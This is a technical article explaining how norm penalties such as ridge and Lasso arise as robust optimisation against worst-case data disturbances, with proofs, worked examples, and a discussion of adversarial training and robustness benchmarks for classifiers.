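# Norm penalties as robust optimisation, and what the equivalence says about neural network robustness

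## What do a norm penalty and a robust optimisation problem each ask for?

Fitting a statistical model means choosing numbers, called weights, that bring its predictions close to the data. If the fit is too close, the model reproduces accidents of that particular data and does badly on anything new. One remedy is a *norm penalty*, a term that grows with the size of the weights and is added to whatever the fitting procedure minimises. Another is *robust optimisation*, which means choosing the weights whose worst result over a set of slightly altered versions of the data is the least bad. For many linear models, the two are the same minimisation problem, with the strength of the penalty set by the size of the alterations allowed.

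### Charging for large weights

A *linear model* multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant, to get a score w·x + b. If the model sorts inputs into two classes, the sign of the score gives the class. In regression, which predicts a quantity such as a house price, the weights are usually written β. If the training inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the true answers form a vector y, the model's errors are y − Xβ. A *loss* turns these errors into one number to minimise. Least squares, the most common loss in regression, adds up their squares.

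A penalised problem minimises the loss plus λ times a measure of the size of the weights, where λ sets how much size matters. The measure is typically a norm, which is a notion of length. A norm is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. For example, the weights (3, −1, 2) have a Euclidean norm of √14 (about 3.7), a sum-of-absolute-values norm of 6, and a maximum norm (the largest absolute entry) of 3. *Ridge regression* adds λ times the squared Euclidean norm to the least-squares loss, and shrinks all the weights. The *Lasso* adds λ times the sum of absolute values, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

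In neural networks the ridge penalty is called *weight decay*. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) credits Krogh and Hertz with first proposing it as a way to improve performance on new data. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step, of size η, against the slope of the loss. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λw to that slope, so each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks them and gives the penalty its name. For plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) shows that shrinking the weights this way is equivalent to adding the penalty.

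Most large networks use other training methods, for which the identity does not hold. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately, at the same rate for every weight; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for language models. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the result as true squared-norm regularisation. *Cautious Weight Decay* instead says that AdamW seems to minimise the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, though nobody has proved that it converges there. The second account looks more plausible, because AdamW settles where λw balances a rescaled gradient rather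 than the gradient itself. Either way, weight decay as engineers now practise it is related to the penalty in the theorems but not identical to it.

### Minimising the worst case

Robust optimisation treats the data in a problem as uncertain. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, a survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), describes the field's model of uncertainty as deterministic and set-based. The user specifies a set of disturbances that the solution must withstand, called the *uncertainty set*, rather than assigning probabilities. Part of the appeal is that these problems can be faster to solve. In the survey's opening example, an investor spreads money over ten assets and wants to limit the chance of a loss. Eight versions of the problem stated with probabilities took about 5.2 hours to solve, while 600 versions stated with uncertainty sets took a little under ten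 minutes.

Applied to regression, the idea gives a *min-max* problem:

min over β of [ max over Δ in U of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖ ]

Here Δ is a table of changes to the training inputs, with the same shape as X, and U is the uncertainty set, which contains the changes allowed. For a given β, the inner part finds the Δ in U that makes the error largest. The outer part finds the β for which this worst-case error is smallest. A larger U protects against more changes but gives a worse fit to the data as recorded. The shape of U determines whether Δ can completely ruin one column, for example, or must spread the changes across the table.

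Suppose the opponent changes a single input x by a vector δ whose norm is at most ε. The score of a linear model with weights w then changes by w·δ. The largest possible change is ε times the *dual norm* of the weights, written ‖w‖_* and defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. Under the maximum norm, the opponent may change every entry of x by up to ε. The best move, given in lecture notes from MIT, is to set each δᵢ to ε times the sign of wᵢ, so that no term of w·δ is negative. With weights (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the opponent adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the score rises by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The dual of the maximum norm is therefore the sum of absolute values, and the dual of the sum of absolute values is the maximum norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

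A limit on the data has thus become a size of the weights, and the central claim builds on that. In its simplest regression form it reads:

min over β of [ max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ε of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ ] = min over β of [ ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ε‖β‖₂ ]

The subscript 2 marks the Euclidean norm. The Frobenius norm, ‖Δ‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of Δ, so bounding it limits the opponent's total change to the table. The right-hand side has no opponent and is an ordinary fit with a norm penalty whose strength λ equals ε. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, trace this line of work back to El Ghaoui and Lebret's 1997 study of least squares with uncertain data. Other uncertainty sets produce other penalties. If the opponent may disturb each column of X separately by up to ε, the penalty uses the sum of the coefficients'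 absolute values instead of their Euclidean norm.

Neither norm in the formula is squared, whereas ridge regression squares both and the Lasso squares its loss. Bertsimas and Copenhaver follow the usual convention of overlooking this difference. The squared and unsquared versions have the same set of solutions as λ varies over its range, but a given λ does not correspond to the same solution in both, so the λ of a ridge regression does not directly give the radius of protection.

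### Attacks on trained models

The opponent in a min-max problem is a mathematical device, but machine learning models also face real opponents. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly to a person, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates demonstrations of such attacks on linear spam filters to 2004, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with coining the term and showing that deep image classifiers were just as easy to manipulate.

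The dual norm measures how much high dimension helps an attacker. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. If a linear model gives each number a weight of size 0.01, and each number can change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a common limit in this research, the worst change moves the score by 0.96. A change of the same size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.017, about 55 times less. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under attack.

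For each training example, *adversarial training* searches for the disturbance within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the disturbed example. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) writes this as a robust optimisation problem in which the worst disturbance is chosen separately for each example. No formula gives the worst disturbance for a deep network, so the search is only approximate.

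Researchers judge a model's robustness by comparing its *clean accuracy*, on unaltered test inputs, with its *robust accuracy*. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of points that a model classifies correctly under every disturbance in the allowed set. Computing that fraction exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and in practice infeasible for large ones. Published figures therefore give the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, and a better attack can only lower them. One model on the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, also named RobustBench, classified 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the standard battery of four attacks, and 73.10% once someone tailored an attack to it.

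### Three things called robust

The word "robust" is easy to misunderstand here because it can describe a way of posing problems, a branch of statistics or a measurable property of a finished model.

In robust optimisation, one chooses a loss and a set of disturbances, then minimises the worst-case loss over that set. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) calls this approach constructive because it makes a given method robust instead of measuring how robust the method already is.

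Robust statistics deals with data that is already corrupted, such as an income survey in which one person typed three extra zeros. The statistician wants an estimate that this entry barely affects, and often gets it by changing the loss, for instance by summing absolute errors instead of squared ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes robust statistics from robust optimisation by when the damage occurs. In robust statistics it occurs before the decision, so the statistician looks for the correction under which the data make most sense, which is a minimum inside a minimum. In robust optimisation it occurs after the decision, so the inner problem is a maximum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) treats both kinds of damage together, as separate steps from a clean distribution to a contaminated sample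 and then to changed conditions at test time. Bertsimas and Copenhaver call the connection between the two fields "not clear" and propose none. They also note that robust optimisation generally keeps the original loss and adds a penalty. A ridge penalty is therefore a poor defence against the mistyped income, because the loss still squares that entry's error.

Robust accuracy estimates how well a model resists disturbed inputs. Adversarial training aims for this resistance through robust optimisation, but a model can have it for other reasons. Randomised smoothing, for example, produces it by taking a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, without solving a min-max problem.

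### From training points to test points

In the formula, Δ changes X, the matrix of training inputs, whereas an attacker of a deployed model changes an input that was not used in training. NIST separates *poisoning*, where the attacker tampers with training data, from *evasion*, where the attacker alters inputs to a deployed model. The robust problem matches neither, because its opponent chooses Δ after the weights are fixed, as in evasion, but can change only the training inputs, as in poisoning.

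Relating robustness on the training samples to error on the test samples requires an assumption. Xu and colleagues, who study a widely used kind of penalised linear classifier, treat the test samples as a disturbed copy of the training samples. If the total disturbance between the two sets stays within a known limit, the penalty bounds the gap between their error rates. The argument is attractive because it does not require the samples to be independent draws from one distribution. But the disturbance needed to turn one photograph of a cat into another is presumably far larger than any attack budget, such as 8/255 per pixel, and a guarantee that has to cover it will be weak.

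In a linear model, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ whatever the input x is, so ε‖w‖_* bounds the change at unseen points exactly as it does at training points. Whether an unseen point is far enough on the correct side of the boundary to remain correctly classified after such a change depends on how well the model generalises. In a deep network, the same δ may barely move the output at one input and reverse the prediction at another, so stable outputs around the training data do not guarantee stable outputs elsewhere.

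If the equivalence held for deep networks, weight decay would already protect them against attacks, and its strength would indicate how much. Weight decay takes only one multiplication per weight at each training step, and it is built into the widely used AdamW optimiser. Adversarial training takes much more computation, because every step includes a search for attacks, and it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four test settings.

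Current practice gives some reason for doubt. In the linear formula, the radius ε and the penalty strength λ are the same number. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adversarial training often includes weight decay too, and models the attack budget and the decay with separate parameters. In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 per entry, the top model, which trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The ordinarily trained network in last place has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The table does not record whether that network used weight decay, so its score alone cannot settle the matter.

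## How does a worst case over the data become a penalty on the weights?

The inner part of the robust problem holds the weights β fixed while the opponent picks a disturbance Δ of the inputs. The *residual* z = y − Xβ is the vector of errors on the data as recorded, and the disturbance changes it to z − Δβ. To make this vector as long as possible, the opponent needs Δβ to be as long as possible and to point opposite to z. One choice of Δ achieves both, which is why the worst case has a simple formula. The radius of the uncertainty set equals the penalty strength, so λ stands for both here.

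### The proof for least squares

Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove the equivalence by finding an upper bound on the error and then a disturbance that reaches it. With the Euclidean loss and a limit of λ on the Frobenius norm of Δ, the bound starts from the triangle inequality:

‖z − Δβ‖₂ ≤ ‖z‖₂ + ‖Δβ‖₂

Each entry of Δβ is one row of Δ multiplied by β, so its absolute value is at most the length of that row times the length of β. Squaring these bounds, adding them over the rows and taking the square root gives ‖Δβ‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F ‖β‖₂, which is at most λ‖β‖₂. So no disturbance in the set can raise the error above ‖z‖₂ + λ‖β‖₂.

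On its own, this makes the penalised objective a safe overestimate of the worst case. To show that it is the worst case, take

Δ̂ = −λ · (z/‖z‖₂)(β/‖β‖₂)ᵀ

This is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a table with the entry −λzᵢβⱼ/(‖z‖₂‖β‖₂) in row i and column j. Such a table has *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here β. The two vectors both have length 1, so the Frobenius norm of Δ̂ is exactly λ and the opponent may use it. Multiplying Δ̂ by β gives a vector of length λ‖β‖₂ that points directly away from z, and subtracting that vector from z gives

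z − Δ̂β = (1 + λ‖β‖₂/‖z‖₂) z

The right-hand side has length ‖z‖₂ + λ‖β‖₂, which equals the upper bound. The disturbance enlarges every existing error by the same proportion. If the fit is exact, the residual z is zero, and any vector of length 1 can replace z/‖z‖₂. If β is zero, the disturbance has no effect and the penalty is also zero.

The equality holds for every β, so the robust and penalised objectives are the same function and have the same minimisers.

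Two groups reached this result independently in 1997. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) let the opponent disturb the targets y as well as the inputs. The survey by Bertsimas and colleagues gives El Ghaoui and Lebret's formula for a joint Frobenius limit of λ as ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + λ√(‖β‖₂² + 1). The extra 1 appears because the targets act as another column of data with its weight fixed at −1, so the same proof applies to the longer weight vector (β, −1). In *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) set separate limits for the inputs and the targets. The limit on the targets then only adds a constant to the worst-case error, so it does not affect the best weights.

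### A separate limit for each column

Each column of X holds one input variable, such as floor area, for all the data points. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) let the change δⱼ to column j have any length up to cⱼ, a limit set separately for each column. They intend this for data in which a noisy processing step produces each variable and the analyst knows roughly how noisy that step is.

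The proof barely changes. Δβ is now the sum of the column changes δⱼ, each multiplied by its weight βⱼ, so its length is at most the sum of cⱼ|βⱼ|. The opponent reaches that limit by moving every column parallel to the residual z, with δⱼ = −cⱼ·sign(βⱼ)·u, where u = z/‖z‖₂. The signs keep the columns' contributions from cancelling. The worst-case error is then ‖y − Xβ‖₂ plus the sum of cⱼ|βⱼ|.

If all the limits equal λ, this is the Lasso penalty, λ‖β‖₁, where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Analysts normally apply the Lasso after scaling the columns to a common length. Unequal limits give a weighted Lasso, which penalises the weights on noisier inputs more heavily. The result is now standard enough that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) teaches it as a theorem.

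The limits are in the units of the inputs, which makes them easier to choose than an abstract penalty strength. Suppose one column holds 400 temperature readings, each accurate to within 0.1 degrees. The error in the whole column then has a Euclidean norm of at most 0.1 × √400 = 2. For random noise, Xu and colleagues suggest choosing cⱼ so that the norm of the disturbance exceeds it only with some small probability, and they show how to bound that probability using only the mean and covariance of the noise. The resulting penalty is still likely to be pessimistic, because the worst case requires all 400 errors to align with the residual, and independent thermometer errors almost never do.

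Xu and colleagues also give a rule that covers both the Frobenius limit and the column limits. The lengths of the columns of Δ form a list, and some norm of that list is limited to λ. If the norm ignores the order and signs of the entries, the penalty is λ times the dual norm of β. The Frobenius limit uses the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual. Separate column limits use the maximum norm, whose dual is the sum of absolute values. If an analyst instead limited the sum of the column lengths, the opponent would put the whole perturbation in the column whose weight is largest in absolute value, and the penalty would be λ times that absolute value.

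The *elastic net* is a regression method that combines the ridge and Lasso penalties. Its robust counterpart allows two disturbances at once, one with a limit on each column and one with a limit on its Frobenius norm. Both can lengthen the residual in its existing direction, so their effects add up.

| Uncertainty set | Worst disturbance, with u = z/‖z‖₂ | Penalty added to ‖y − Xβ‖₂ |
|---|---|---|
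| Frobenius norm of Δ at most λ | −λuβᵀ/‖β‖₂ | λ‖β‖₂ (ridge, unsquared) |
| Each column of Δ at most λ long | column j is −λ·sign(βⱼ)·u | λ‖β‖₁ (Lasso) |
| Sum of a disturbance with columns at most λ long and one with Frobenius norm at most μ | the sum of the two above, with μ for λ in the first | λ‖β‖₁ + μ‖β‖₂ (elastic net) |

For the elastic net, Bertsimas and Copenhaver state a limit on each entry of Δ, where the table has a limit on each column. Theirs looks like a slip, because they describe the disturbance as "feature-wise" and a later theorem in the same paper shows that an entrywise limit does not give an exact penalty under the Euclidean loss.

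### The worst case in numbers

Suppose there are two data points with two inputs each, the residual is (3, 4), the weights are β = (1, −2) and λ = 0.1. The residual has length 5 and the weights have length √5 ≈ 2.236. With the Frobenius limit, the worst-case error is 5 + 0.1 × 2.236 ≈ 5.224.

The disturbance that causes it is −0.1 times the column (0.6, 0.8) times the row (1, −2)/√5:

- first data point: −0.027 on the first input and +0.054 on the second
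- second data point: −0.036 on the first input and +0.072 on the second

The second input changes twice as much as the first because its weight is twice as large, and the second data point changes more than the first because its original error was larger. The predictions fall by 0.134 and 0.179, so the residual grows to (3.134, 4.179), which has length 5.224.

With the column limits, the first column changes by (−0.06, −0.08) and the second by (0.06, 0.08). The residual becomes (3.18, 4.24), of length 5.3, which matches 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 2). The increase is larger than before because the opponent can now change each column by up to 0.1. This disturbance has a Frobenius norm of 0.141, so it lies outside the first set.

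### Does a penalty identify its uncertainty set?

Theorem 1 of Bertsimas and Copenhaver is more general than either of these cases, since the loss g and the penalty h can be any two norms. The uncertainty set contains every Δ for which g(Δx) ≤ λh(x) at every x. The upper bound follows because g(z − Δβ) ≤ g(z) + g(Δβ) ≤ g(z) + λh(β). The disturbance Δ̂ = −λzvᵀ/g(z) reaches this bound, where v is a vector with dual norm 1 and v·β = h(β). Such a v exists by the definition of the dual norm. Δ̂ belongs to the set because g(Δ̂x) = λ|v·x| ≤ λh(x).

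Stated this way, the theorem is nearly circular, because the penalty defines the set and so every norm penalty protects against something. The result becomes informative when the set can also be described without referring to the penalty. This is possible for the sum of absolute values, where the set consists of exactly those Δ whose columns all have length at most λ.

For the Euclidean penalty, the theorem gives the set of all Δ whose *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector, is at most λ. This set contains the Frobenius set and is usually much larger. With 1,000 data points and 100 inputs, it includes disturbances with a Frobenius norm of 10λ. Both sets give the same penalty because the worst disturbance has rank one, and the two norms are equal for tables of rank one. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that a whole family of sets leads to this penalty. A penalty therefore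 does not identify a unique uncertainty set, but it does identify a largest one, the set in Theorem 1, because a set containing any other Δ would break the upper bound when z = 0. That largest set is the relevant one for judging what an existing ridge model withstands.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver also derive the Lasso penalty from the number of nonzero weights instead of the sum of their absolute values, to answer the objection that the set was chosen to produce the penalty. They take every Δ such that, for all β with entries between −1 and 1, ‖Δβ‖₂ is at most λ times the number of nonzero weights in β. These Δ form the column-limited set again, so the Lasso follows without the usual argument that the sum of absolute values is the best convex stand-in for the count. However, the derivation still begins with a chosen penalty. Measured noise in the inputs, as in the temperature example, seems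 a better reason for using this set.

### Squared and unsquared losses

Squaring the loss, as ridge regression and the Lasso do, leaves the solution of the robust problem unchanged, because the weights with the smallest worst-case error also have the smallest worst-case squared error. What squaring spoils is the separation into a loss and a penalty:

(‖z‖₂ + ε‖β‖₂)² = ‖z‖₂² + 2ε‖z‖₂‖β‖₂ + ε²‖β‖₂²

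The middle term depends on both the residual and the weights, so this is not a ridge objective. (The radius is ε again, to distinguish it from the λ of ridge regression.) Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that exact equivalences exist for the squared loss but require more complicated uncertainty sets.

The conversion between ε and λ follows from the condition for a minimum. At a minimum of ‖z‖₂ + ε‖β‖₂ where neither z nor β is zero, the slope vanishes, which means that Xᵀz/‖z‖₂ = εβ/‖β‖₂. Multiplying both sides by ‖z‖₂ gives Xᵀz = λβ with

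λ = ε‖z‖₂/‖β‖₂

This is the condition for a minimum of the ridge objective ‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ‖β‖₂². The same calculation for the objective ‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ‖β‖₁ gives λ = 2ε‖z‖₂.

Both formulas contain the residual at the solution, so we cannot convert ε to λ before solving the problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues find the ridge λ by solving an equation in one unknown that has at most one positive root. They call this automatic regularisation because the algorithm sets λ from the data. The user still has to choose ε, though that choice is arguably easier to justify than a choice of λ.

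A case with one input shows the sizes involved. Let the targets be (3, 4), the input (0.5, −0.2) and ε = 0.1. Ordinary least squares gives a weight of 2.41, and the robust problem gives 0.72 with a residual of length 4.91. The same 0.72 comes out of a ridge regression with λ ≈ 0.68 and out of a Lasso with λ ≈ 0.98. (With a single input the Frobenius and column limits coincide, which is why one robust solution matches both.)

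In the other direction, a ridge solution with strength λ corresponds to a radius of ε = λ‖β‖₂/‖z‖₂. A larger λ shrinks β, so the radius grows much more slowly than λ and never passes ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂. In the example, that limit is 0.7/5 = 0.14, so raising λ from 0.68 to a million raises the radius only from 0.1 to just under 0.14. At radii of 0.14 or more, the robust solution is exactly zero, which ridge regression reaches only as λ goes to infinity. Chandrasekaran and colleagues find that if the data allow an exact fit, the robust solution can remain that fit for small positive radii, which all correspond to λ = 0.

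*Robust approximation*, a section of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook on convex optimisation, also derives ridge regression by averaging over random noise in the data instead of taking the worst case. If each entry of X has independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the expected sum of squared errors over m data points is ‖y − Xβ‖₂² + mσ²‖β‖₂². This is exactly the usual ridge regression objective, with λ = mσ².

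A given λ corresponds to very different amounts of disturbance under the two interpretations. In the example with one input, λ ≈ 0.68 is the right penalty for random noise with a typical length of about 0.83, or for a worst-case disturbance of length 0.1. So a ridge penalty matched to the random noise in the data protects against deliberate changes only about an eighth as large. This example has only two data points, and the ratio will vary with the data.

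Boyd and Vandenberghe also give an example in which protecting against the largest errors rules out the smallest ones. They took a problem with 50 equations and 20 unknowns and randomly disturbed the matrix 100,000 times, by roughly 10% in two known directions. The error of ordinary least squares ranged from about 0.52 to 4.9, while the error of the robust solution stayed between 2.0 and 2.6. The error of a ridge solution with λ = 1 also varied far less than that of ordinary least squares, but ridge was not the exact robust solution, because disturbances limited to two directions do not reduce to a simple norm penalty.

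### Why the Lasso sets weights to zero

The usual explanation for the zeros in a Lasso solution is that each input adds to the penalty in proportion to the size of its weight, so an input gets zero weight if it would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. In Xu and colleagues' explanation, an input gets zero weight if an opponent could make it useless with an allowed disturbance to the data.

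Suppose the targets are still (3, 4) and the limit is still 0.1, but the single input is now (0.5, −0.3). With a weight of zero, the residual is (3, 4), which points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The input's component in this direction is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.06. This is below the limit, so the opponent can remove all of it by changing the input to (0.464, −0.348), which is at right angles to the targets and so cannot help to predict them. The best weight is therefore zero. For the earlier input, (0.5, −0.2), the component is 0.14. The opponent can remove only 0.1 of it, so the input still helps to predict the targets and the best weight is not zero.

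For many inputs, the theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns a group of input columns and the span of those columns together with the targets. If every column outside the group is nearly at right angles to this span, the outside columns get zero weight. "Nearly" means that each outside column's projection onto the span has length at most c, the limit on the change to each column.

To prove this, we first remove that part from each outside column. What remains is at right angles to everything useful, so giving it weight can only increase the error, and the best solution of the altered problem gives it zero weight. We then restore the original columns and let the opponent disturb them by up to c. The worst-case error of that solution stays the same, because it puts no weight on these columns. The worst-case error of any other solution is at least as large as before, because the opponent can recreate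 the altered columns, so the solution with zero weights is still the best.

The argument depends on each column having its own limit. A Frobenius limit applies to all the columns together, so disturbing one column more leaves less for the others. The worst disturbance changes each column in proportion to its weight, so a column with a tiny weight is barely disturbed. If the other weights have Euclidean norm ‖β‖₂, adding a small weight t raises the norm by only about t²/(2‖β‖₂), while the reduction in error is proportional to t. Any input even slightly correlated with the residual therefore gets a small weight, which is why ridge regression shrinks weights but almost never removes them.

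The Lasso's robustness applies to its error, but small changes in the data can still change its weights a lot. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm that produces sparse solutions cannot also be *stable*, in the sense that changing one training example changes the result only slightly. For instance, when two inputs are nearly identical, the Lasso may keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice.

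## When do robust regression and penalised regression give different answers?

In the proof for least squares, the opponent made Δβ as long as possible and pointed it directly away from the residual. Some uncertainty sets do not allow both at once. Suppose the opponent can set each entry of Δ independently to any value between −ε and ε. Each entry of Δβ can then independently take any value between −ε‖β‖₁ and ε‖β‖₁, so the possible vectors Δβ fill a box. The longest of these vectors end at the box's corners, and a residual rarely points towards a corner.

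For the same residual (3, 4) and weights (1, −2), with ε = 0.1, the opponent can move each error by up to 0.3 because ‖β‖₁ = 3. In the worst case, the errors become (3.3, 4.3), which has length 5.420. Adding the Lasso penalty of 0.3 to the original length of 5 gives 5.3, which is too low. Adding the length of the longest possible Δβ, 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.424, gives 5.424, which is slightly too high because (0.3, 0.3) and (3, 4) point in slightly different directions.

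### Bounds from both sides

Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that this happens whenever the loss and the uncertainty set do not match, apart from two special losses. In their Theorem 4, the loss is a p-norm, ‖z‖_p = (Σ|zᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and the opponent faces a limit of ε on the q-norm of all the entries of Δ. The case p = 2 is the Euclidean loss, and q = ∞ is the entrywise limit. For m data points, let c be the largest p-norm that a vector with m entries can have if its q-norm is 1, and let c′ be the same quantity with p and q exchanged. Then

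‖z‖_p + (ε/c′)‖β‖_* ≤ worst-case loss ≤ ‖z‖_p + εc‖β‖_*

where ‖β‖_* is the dual of the q-norm. If p = q, both constants are 1, the two bounds meet, and the exact equivalence returns. For the Euclidean loss and the entrywise limit, c = √m and c′ = 1, which gives the 5.424 and the 5.3 above.

Neither bound can be improved in general. When p and q differ and p is neither 1 nor infinite, the upper bound is exact only for residuals on finitely many lines through the origin. In the entrywise case, these are the residuals whose entries all have the same absolute value. The worst case is close to the lower bound when one data point has nearly all the error. For example, the residual (5, 0) has the same length as (3, 4), but its worst case is only 5.308.

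The radius therefore no longer determines the strength of the penalty. With an entrywise limit of ε, the strength that reproduces the worst case depends on the residual and lies between ε and √m·ε. For m = 442 data points, the upper end is about 21 times the lower.

The two exceptions are the sum of absolute errors (p = 1) and the largest absolute error (p = ∞). For the sum, the opponent can add 0.3 to each absolute error, whatever its size, so the worst case in the example is 7 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.6. For the largest error, the worst case is 4 + 0.3 = 4.3. In both cases the increase depends only on the weights, so it is a true penalty.

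| Uncertainty set | Penalty with Euclidean loss | Penalty with sum of absolute errors | Penalty with largest absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of Δ at most ε | ε‖β‖₂ | √m·ε‖β‖₂ | ε‖β‖₂ |
| Each column of Δ at most ε long | ε‖β‖₁ | √m·ε‖β‖₁ | ε‖β‖₁ |
| Each row of Δ at most ε in some norm | no exact penalty | mε‖β‖_* | ε‖β‖_* |

### A separate budget for every data point

The last row of the table is the one that matters for adversarial training. Each row of Δ is the change to one data point. Limiting every entry of Δ to ε is the same as limiting every row to ε in the maximum norm. This is a per-sample budget, so the opponent can change every data point by the full amount at once. The sets that produce ridge and Lasso penalties instead have a total budget, either for all of Δ or for each column, so a larger change to one data point leaves less for the others.

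Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study the per-sample problem with squared errors. Their objective follows from a short argument. If a data point has the residual r = y − x·β, a perturbation δ changes it to r − δ·β. The size of δ·β is at most ε‖β‖_*, and the opponent can choose its sign to enlarge the error, so the worst absolute error is |r| + ε‖β‖_*. Because each point has its own budget, the opponent can do this at every point simultaneously. Adversarial training therefore minimises

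mean of (|r| + ε‖β‖_*)²

which contains no inner maximisation and is convex in β. Expanding the square gives

mean of r² + 2ε‖β‖_* × (mean of |r|) + ε²‖β‖_*²

The first term is the ordinary squared loss and the third is a penalty on the weights. The middle term multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the errors, so no penalty that depends only on β can reproduce it at every β.

A product of this kind also appeared when we squared the objective for a total budget, and there it was harmless, because taking the square root separated the loss from the penalty again. The comparison is easiest with the *square-root Lasso*, the name statisticians give to the Lasso with an unsquared loss. Scaled by the number of data points, it minimises the root mean square of the residuals plus ε‖β‖₁. Its square is

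mean of r² + 2ε‖β‖₁ × (root mean square of r) + ε²‖β‖₁²

For attacks in the maximum norm, whose dual is ‖β‖₁, this differs from the adversarial objective only in using the root mean square of the residuals instead of their mean absolute value. For residuals of 3 and 4, these are 3.536 and 3.5, which accounts for the gap between 5.424 and 5.420. The mean absolute value is never larger than the root mean square, and the two are equal only when all the residuals have the same absolute value.

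### Robust solutions that no penalty produces

When the robust and penalised objectives differ, their minimisers can differ too. The *regularisation path* is the set of all solutions that the penalised problem gives as the penalty strength varies, and the robust problem has a corresponding path as its radius varies. Bertsimas and Copenhaver state in Theorem 5 that the two paths may have no point in common.

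That is too strong, and the example they offer for it contains an error. The example has a single input with values (2, 1, 0), targets of (1, 1, 1), and a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to the input. They give the robust solution as 3/5 at every radius, while the penalised solutions all lie below 3/5. But minimising the worst case directly gives (3 − ε)/(5 + ε²) for radii up to 3. This falls from 3/5 to 0 as the radius grows, so every robust solution here is also a penalised solution. More generally, if the uncertainty set is a ball in some norm, both methods give all-zero weights once the radius or the penalty is large enough, so they always share at least that solution.

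A weaker version of the theorem is true: an individual robust solution can lie off the penalty path. Suppose there are ten data points with one input, which equals 1 for all of them. Nine targets are 1 and the tenth is 0. Least squares gives a weight of 0.9, the average target. Any norm penalty pulls the weight towards zero, so penalised solutions are always below 0.9. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 minimises

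9(1 − 0.9β)² + (1.1β)²

for weights between 0 and 1, and the answer is about 0.953. Protecting against changes to the input has made the weight larger.

This happens because the middle term of the expanded objective contains the mean absolute error, which is smallest at the median target, 1. For small radii, the pull towards the median outweighs the pull towards zero. For radii between 0.2 and 0.5 the weight is exactly 1, so the model fits the nine agreeing points perfectly. The weight falls below 0.9 and rejoins the penalty path only beyond a radius of 0.6. Although the per-sample opponent in this problem never changes the targets, training against it gives some protection against a bad target value, which a ridge penalty does not.

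### Why the solutions usually agree

In most data the two methods give much closer answers than in this example. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a condition under which they match exactly. Let sᵢ be the sign of the residual of data point i at the adversarial solution, and suppose that no residual is zero. If Xᵀs = 0, meaning that each input has the same total over the points with positive residuals as over those with negative ones, then the adversarial solution also minimises

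mean of r² + (ε‖β‖_* + s·y/m)²

As long as the signs of the residuals do not change, the mean absolute residual equals s·(y − Xβ)/m. If Xᵀs = 0, the part containing β vanishes, leaving the constant s·y/m. The middle term is then a constant times ‖β‖_*, which is an ordinary penalty. The solution is therefore a Lasso solution for attacks in the maximum norm and a ridge solution for attacks in the Euclidean norm, for some penalty strength λ. No closed formula converts ε to λ.

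A simpler set of requirements guarantees this condition: the targets are positive, each input variable has mean zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. The weights are small enough if ‖β‖_* is at most the smallest value of yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖. All the residuals then have the same sign, and Xᵀs = 0 because the inputs are centred. Shifting the data can meet the first two requirements, but the third holds only for heavily shrunken solutions.

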